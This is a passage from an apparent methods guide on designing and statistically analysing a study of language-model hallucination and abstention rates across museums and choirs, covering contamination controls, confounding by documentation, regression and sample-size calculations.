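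Unpublished facts can also be used to estimate the share of lucky guesses, which the correction above requires. If the year has never been online, the model can't have learned it from the web, so a right answer is almost certainly a guess. The estimate is the share of right answers among those the model gives. Invented choirs can't provide this estimate because they have no right answer. The tester must first search thoroughly for each year in every relevant language, because a year that seems unpublished may still be online.

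Publishing the answers spoils them for later tests. Once the years are on a public website, developers may train on them, and the choirs no longer count as undocumented. Moon found that 86 of the study's questions already appeared in one model's public training data, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

Keeping all the answers secret prevents this, but then outsiders can't check the references. A compromise is to publish a random half. If later models do better on the published half, the difference shows how much they gained from publication. Publishing half would also be a rare experiment on the effect of documentation, because chance rather than fame would decide which choirs got a web page.

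### Building the study

A study of museums and choirs could follow these steps:

1. **Sort subjects by documentation within each domain.** Count how often each subject appears with the relevant fact in a large open text collection, and divide the subjects into bands. Both domains need subjects in every band. This is possible because King's College, Cambridge, has a famous choir and many villages have a one-room museum.
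2. **Ask matching questions.** Ask every museum and choir for its founding year, first leader and town, always starting from the name of the institution. Reverse questions are harder for many models.
3. **Add controls.** Include invented museums and choirs, and real ones whose founding years have never been published.
4. **Use two main prompts.** One just asks the question. The other adds that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. A third prompt, which asks for a best guess, can then go to the questions the model declined, to show whether it could have answered them.
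5. **Repeat each question.** Ask it several times in separate conversations, because a model may abstain once and guess the next time.
6. **Check the grader.** Have people label a sample of replies from each domain and documentation band without knowing which model wrote them.
7. **Test for encoded facts.** Where a source passage exists, check whether the model can complete it. This shows whether the model abstains more on facts it never learned than on facts it can't recall, which Calderon and colleagues' test left open.

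The tester should also write down the main comparison before seeing the results. Two prompts, several bands and three types of question allow many comparisons, and one is likely to look striking by chance.

### Separating domain from documentation

The simplest analysis compares museums and choirs within each band, then combines the bands using the same weights for both. In this made-up example, "share" means the fraction of a domain's non-correct replies that fall in each band.

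| Documentation | Museums: hallucination rate | Museums: share | Choirs: hallucination rate | Choirs: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 60% | 10% | 64% | 60% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 54% | 30% |
| Thick | 40% | 60% | 44% | 10% |
| Overall | 45% | | 59% | |
| Overall, with equal weights | 50% | | 54% | |

A larger share of the choirs are thinly documented, which accounts for 10 points of the 14-point raw gap. With the same mix of documentation, the gap is 4 points. The raw 59% is still the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a model about choirs, because real choirs tend to be obscure. The adjusted figure helps explain why the domains differ.

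A regression does the same job without dividing subjects into bands, and can include other predictors, such as language and question type. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used one to estimate how far different factors contributed to needless refusals. For this study, the tester would take only the replies that weren't correct and predict whether each was a wrong answer or an abstention. The result might be:

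log-odds of a wrong answer = 0.8 + 0.2 × choir − 0.4 × log₁₀(mentions)

"Choir" is 1 for a choir and 0 for a museum. With 100 mentions, the formula gives log-odds of 0 for a museum and 0.2 for a choir, which are probabilities of 50% and 55%. With 10,000 mentions, the probabilities fall to 31% and 35%. In this example, documentation matters much more than domain. (Subjects with no mentions need a category of their own, because zero has no logarithm.)

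If documentation affects answers about museums and choirs differently, the regression needs a term that multiplies domain by documentation. If the two domains hardly overlap in documentation, no formula can separate the effect of domain from the effect of documentation. The regression would still produce a number, but only by extrapolating to famous choirs or obscure museums, which the data barely include.

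A poor measure of documentation causes a subtler error. Among obscure subjects, page views barely correlate with training exposure, so adjusting for page views would remove only part of documentation's effect. The rest would appear in the "choir" coefficient, and the tester might conclude that models are unusually likely to fabricate answers about choirs.

Answers to several questions about the same choir are also not independent, so the analysis has to account for this. A model can give each subject its own baseline, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a model can fail to detect weak clustering and silently revert to an ordinary regression. Clustered standard errors are simpler. They widen the margin of error to allow for related answers, but they need enough subjects to work well. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50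 clusters as the usual minimum.

### How many questions?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Questions about museums can't be reused for choirs, so comparing domains requires the standard formula for two separate proportions. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, also offers a calculation of this kind.

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a hallucination rate of 50% from one of 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of replies needed in each domain is:

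(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, counted in both directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 385 are *non-correct* replies, since the hallucination rate excludes correct ones, so a domain that the model knows better needs more questions. If the model gets 80% of museum questions right, only one in five produces a non-correct reply, and the test needs about 1,925 museum questions. If it gets 20% of choir questions right, about 480 choir questions are enough.

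Asking five questions about each subject saves work but adds less information than asking about five subjects. If replies about the same subject have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by this factor:

1 + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 1.8

That makes about 3,465 museum questions and 865 choir questions, or 693 museums and 173 choirs at five questions each. The factor is somewhat cautious, especially for museums, because five questions about a museum produce only one non-correct reply on average.

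Repeating the same question adds even less. If five replies to one question have a correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent replies. Repetition shows how consistently a model abstains, but it can't replace new questions.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more replies. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 non-correct replies per domain, four times as many as telling 50% from 60%. Comparing more domains also increases the number needed. Six domains make 15 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 54%. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 15, which raises the requirement for telling 50% from 60% to about 700 non-correct replies per domain.
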